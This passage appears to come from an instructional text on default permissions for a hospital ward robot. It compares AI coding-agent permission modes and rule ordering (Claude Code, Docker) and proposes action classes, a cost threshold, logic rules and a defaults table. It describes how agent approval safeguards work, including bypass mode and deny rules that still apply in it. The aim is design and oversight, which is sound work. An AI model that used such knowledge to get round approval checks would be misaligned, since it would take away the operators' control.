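| Bypass permissions | The software approves it |

The mode names can mislead. Anthropic notes that the configuration value for Manual mode is "default", so setting the mode to "default" makes the agent ask for approval. "Don't ask" sounds permissive but is close to a prohibitive default, with exceptions for some built-in actions that never need approval. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post about these settings, adds that "Don't ask" also blocks the tool the agent uses to ask its user questions, so the agent may leave work unfinished because it can't get an answer. A ward robot that is not allowed to interrupt staff at night would have the same problem.

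According to Anthropic, a deny rule blocks an action even in bypass mode, and most modes never automatically approve changes to certain protected files. The settings thus treat a few actions as a separate class. The Prompt Shelf, an unofficial guide, describes further classes: reading a file needs no approval, approval to edit files lasts until the session ends, and approval for a system command lasts permanently within a project. A robot's permission to move one chair on a ward should probably expire sooner than either of these approvals.

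Developers who build other agents with Anthropic's tools can replace the fixed default with their own function, which decides whatever the rules and modes leave open. A hospital could use such a function to look up the class of each action.

The order of the checks also matters. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for another agent system, places allow rules before the fallback to asking, and a safety mode decides about anything that no rule matched. Neither system lets a permission override a ban. Suppose a robot has the rules "ask before moving furniture" and "you may move empty wheeled chairs". With Claude Code's order, it would ask before moving any chair. If it checked allow rules before ask rules, it would move the empty wheeled chairs without asking.

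A person's refusal can also include a reason that the robot can use. Anthropic says that if someone rejects a request in Claude Code and gives a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues, whereas a refusal without one stops the current turn. A robot told "no, she's leaning on it" could look for another route, and perhaps learn what to check next time.

### What should decide the choice

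These designs differ mainly because their builders had to guard against different harms. A wrongly released missile kills people, while a blocked message in a laboratory loses someone an afternoon of work. Five considerations help estimate the numbers in the cost rule for a new class of action.

**Severity** affects both *H* and *B*. SocialBot's prohibitive default suits private information because disclosing it usually does more damage than refusing to. In an emergency, refusing to act can do more damage. If entering a fallen patient's room has *H* = 5 and *B* = 100, the robot should go in unless it is more than 95% sure that entry is unacceptable.

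**Reversibility** affects how much lasting harm a mistake does. A permissive default suits actions that staff can see and quickly undo, so it does not suit recording.

**Coverage** affects *p*. If people who know the ward have reviewed a class of actions and forbidden the bad ones, the remaining actions are probably acceptable. The lack of a rule is much weaker evidence that an action is acceptable in a class that nobody has reviewed, such as recording.

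Asking a person is an option only if that person can reply in time, knows the facts and has authority over the matter. Until the person replies, the robot should follow the stricter verdict, as it does with a new norm.

The robot can get a starting value for *p* from whether people taught it the rules as prohibitions or permissions. In the earlier example with ten rooms, an unmentioned room had a 7.5% chance of being closed after two prohibitions and a 92.5% chance after two permissions. With *H* and *B* both at 5, the threshold is 50%, so the robot would enter in the first case and stay out in the second. For an isolation room with *H* = 100, the threshold falls below 5%, so the robot should stay out in both cases.

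### Splitting one norm base into classes

The builder can keep a single norm base and attach a class to each action. The class should depend on what the action does to people and not on its name, because "speak" covers both an arrival greeting and a disclosed diagnosis. Three classes are enough for the ward:

- ordinary actions, which are permitted unless a norm forbids them;
- ask-first actions, which need a person's approval unless a norm settles them;
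- sensitive actions, which are forbidden unless a norm permits them.

An action can easily belong to two of these classes. If a visitor asks why the robot is waiting in the corridor and it answers "the patient is asleep", it is both speaking, which is ordinary, and disclosing a patient's condition, which is sensitive. The stricter class should apply, with sensitive the strictest, then ask-first, then ordinary. Where possible, the robot should do the ordinary part without the sensitive one. For example, it could say "I'm waiting to make a delivery" without mentioning the patient.

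An action with no class should count as sensitive, and the software should report it so that somebody can classify it. This covers a new skill that arrives with an update. The earlier program needed every unregulated action to belong to exactly one class, and four lines now guarantee that:

- sensitive(A) if tag(A, sensitive)
- sensitive(A) if action(A), not tagged(A)
- ask_first(A) if tag(A, ask_first), not sensitive(A)
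- ordinary(A) if tag(A, ordinary), not sensitive(A), not ask_first(A)

Here "tagged(A)" means that the action has at least one of the three tags. The program settles the classes before it applies the defaults. The permissive and prohibitive lines for ordinary and sensitive actions stay as they were, and the new class needs one more:

- ask(A) if ask_first(A), not permitted(A), not forbidden(A)

An action's tag can depend on the situation. Moving a chair could be ordinary if the robot has evidence that nobody is within reach, and ask-first if it lacks that evidence. A robot with a broken sensor would then ask before moving the chair, which reduces the risk that someone falls.

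The strict ordering causes problems when a class is broad enough to include ordinary actions. If "uses a camera" counted as sensitive, the robot could not drive, since it needs its cameras to see. "Stores or sends images of people" is a better description. Emergencies need explicit norms for a similar reason. Calling a nurse to a patient who has fallen discloses something about the patient, so the default for the sensitive class would forbid the call. If the program infers permission from obligation, an obligation to call for help makes the call permitted before any default applies.

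The agent modes described earlier apply one setting to every unregulated action, so a planner would need a separate mode for each class. The planner should also never trade off an action in one class against actions in another, because doing so was the flaw in cautious mode.

### The ward robot's defaults

The following table applies this reasoning to the ward by assigning a default to each class of action. Its last column lists the norms that the hospital should state explicitly, including R1 to R4.

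| Class of action | If no norm covers it | Explicit norms |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, turning and waiting in shared areas | Permitted | Keep doorways clear and give way to emergency teams |
| Moving furniture in the corridor | Permitted if the robot knows that nobody is within reach; otherwise ask | Do not move medical equipment |
| Entering patients' rooms | Ask | R1 and R3, and permission to enter an ordinary room on an errand when the robot knows that the patient is awake |
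| Using lifts | Forbidden | R4, with no lifts during a fire alarm |
| Carrying items that are not on the nurse's list | Ask | R2 |
| Recording people or disclosing information about them | Forbidden | Any exceptions that the privacy officer approves |
| Touching patients or anything attached to them | Forbidden | Any exceptions that clinical staff approve |
| Anything without a class | Forbidden, with a report to the builder | None until somebody classifies it |

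In an emergency, the robot's standing obligation to call staff and its permission to enter the room should apply whatever the default, so the table does not cover emergencies.

The sister still has to confirm the permission to enter awake patients' rooms. The default remains "ask" for isolation rooms and for cases where the robot can't tell whether the patient is awake. The default for lifts follows from the wording of R4.

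A robot following the table is less cautious with furniture than the wording of R1 to R4 alone suggested, because a question about a chair with nobody near it is rarely worth a nurse's time. A hospital whose patients often leave walking frames in the corridor might reasonably choose a larger *H* so that the robot keeps asking.

If every unregulated action were forbidden, the robot could not take a listed dose out of the pharmacy, even for an awake patient. With a separate default for each class, it may travel along the corridor, take the staff lift and move an empty chair. The new norm lets it enter the room, and R2 covers the delivery. It still may not record anything on the way, and the builder can also leave the microphone's topic out of every node's permissions in case someone misclassifies recording.

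The hospital should restrict who can change the classes, just as it should restrict who can change the planner's mode. Ward staff could reasonably reclassify furniture after reviewing a series of requests. Moving recording out of the sensitive class should require the privacy officer's approval, because the robot would be storing other people's conversations for the staff's convenience.
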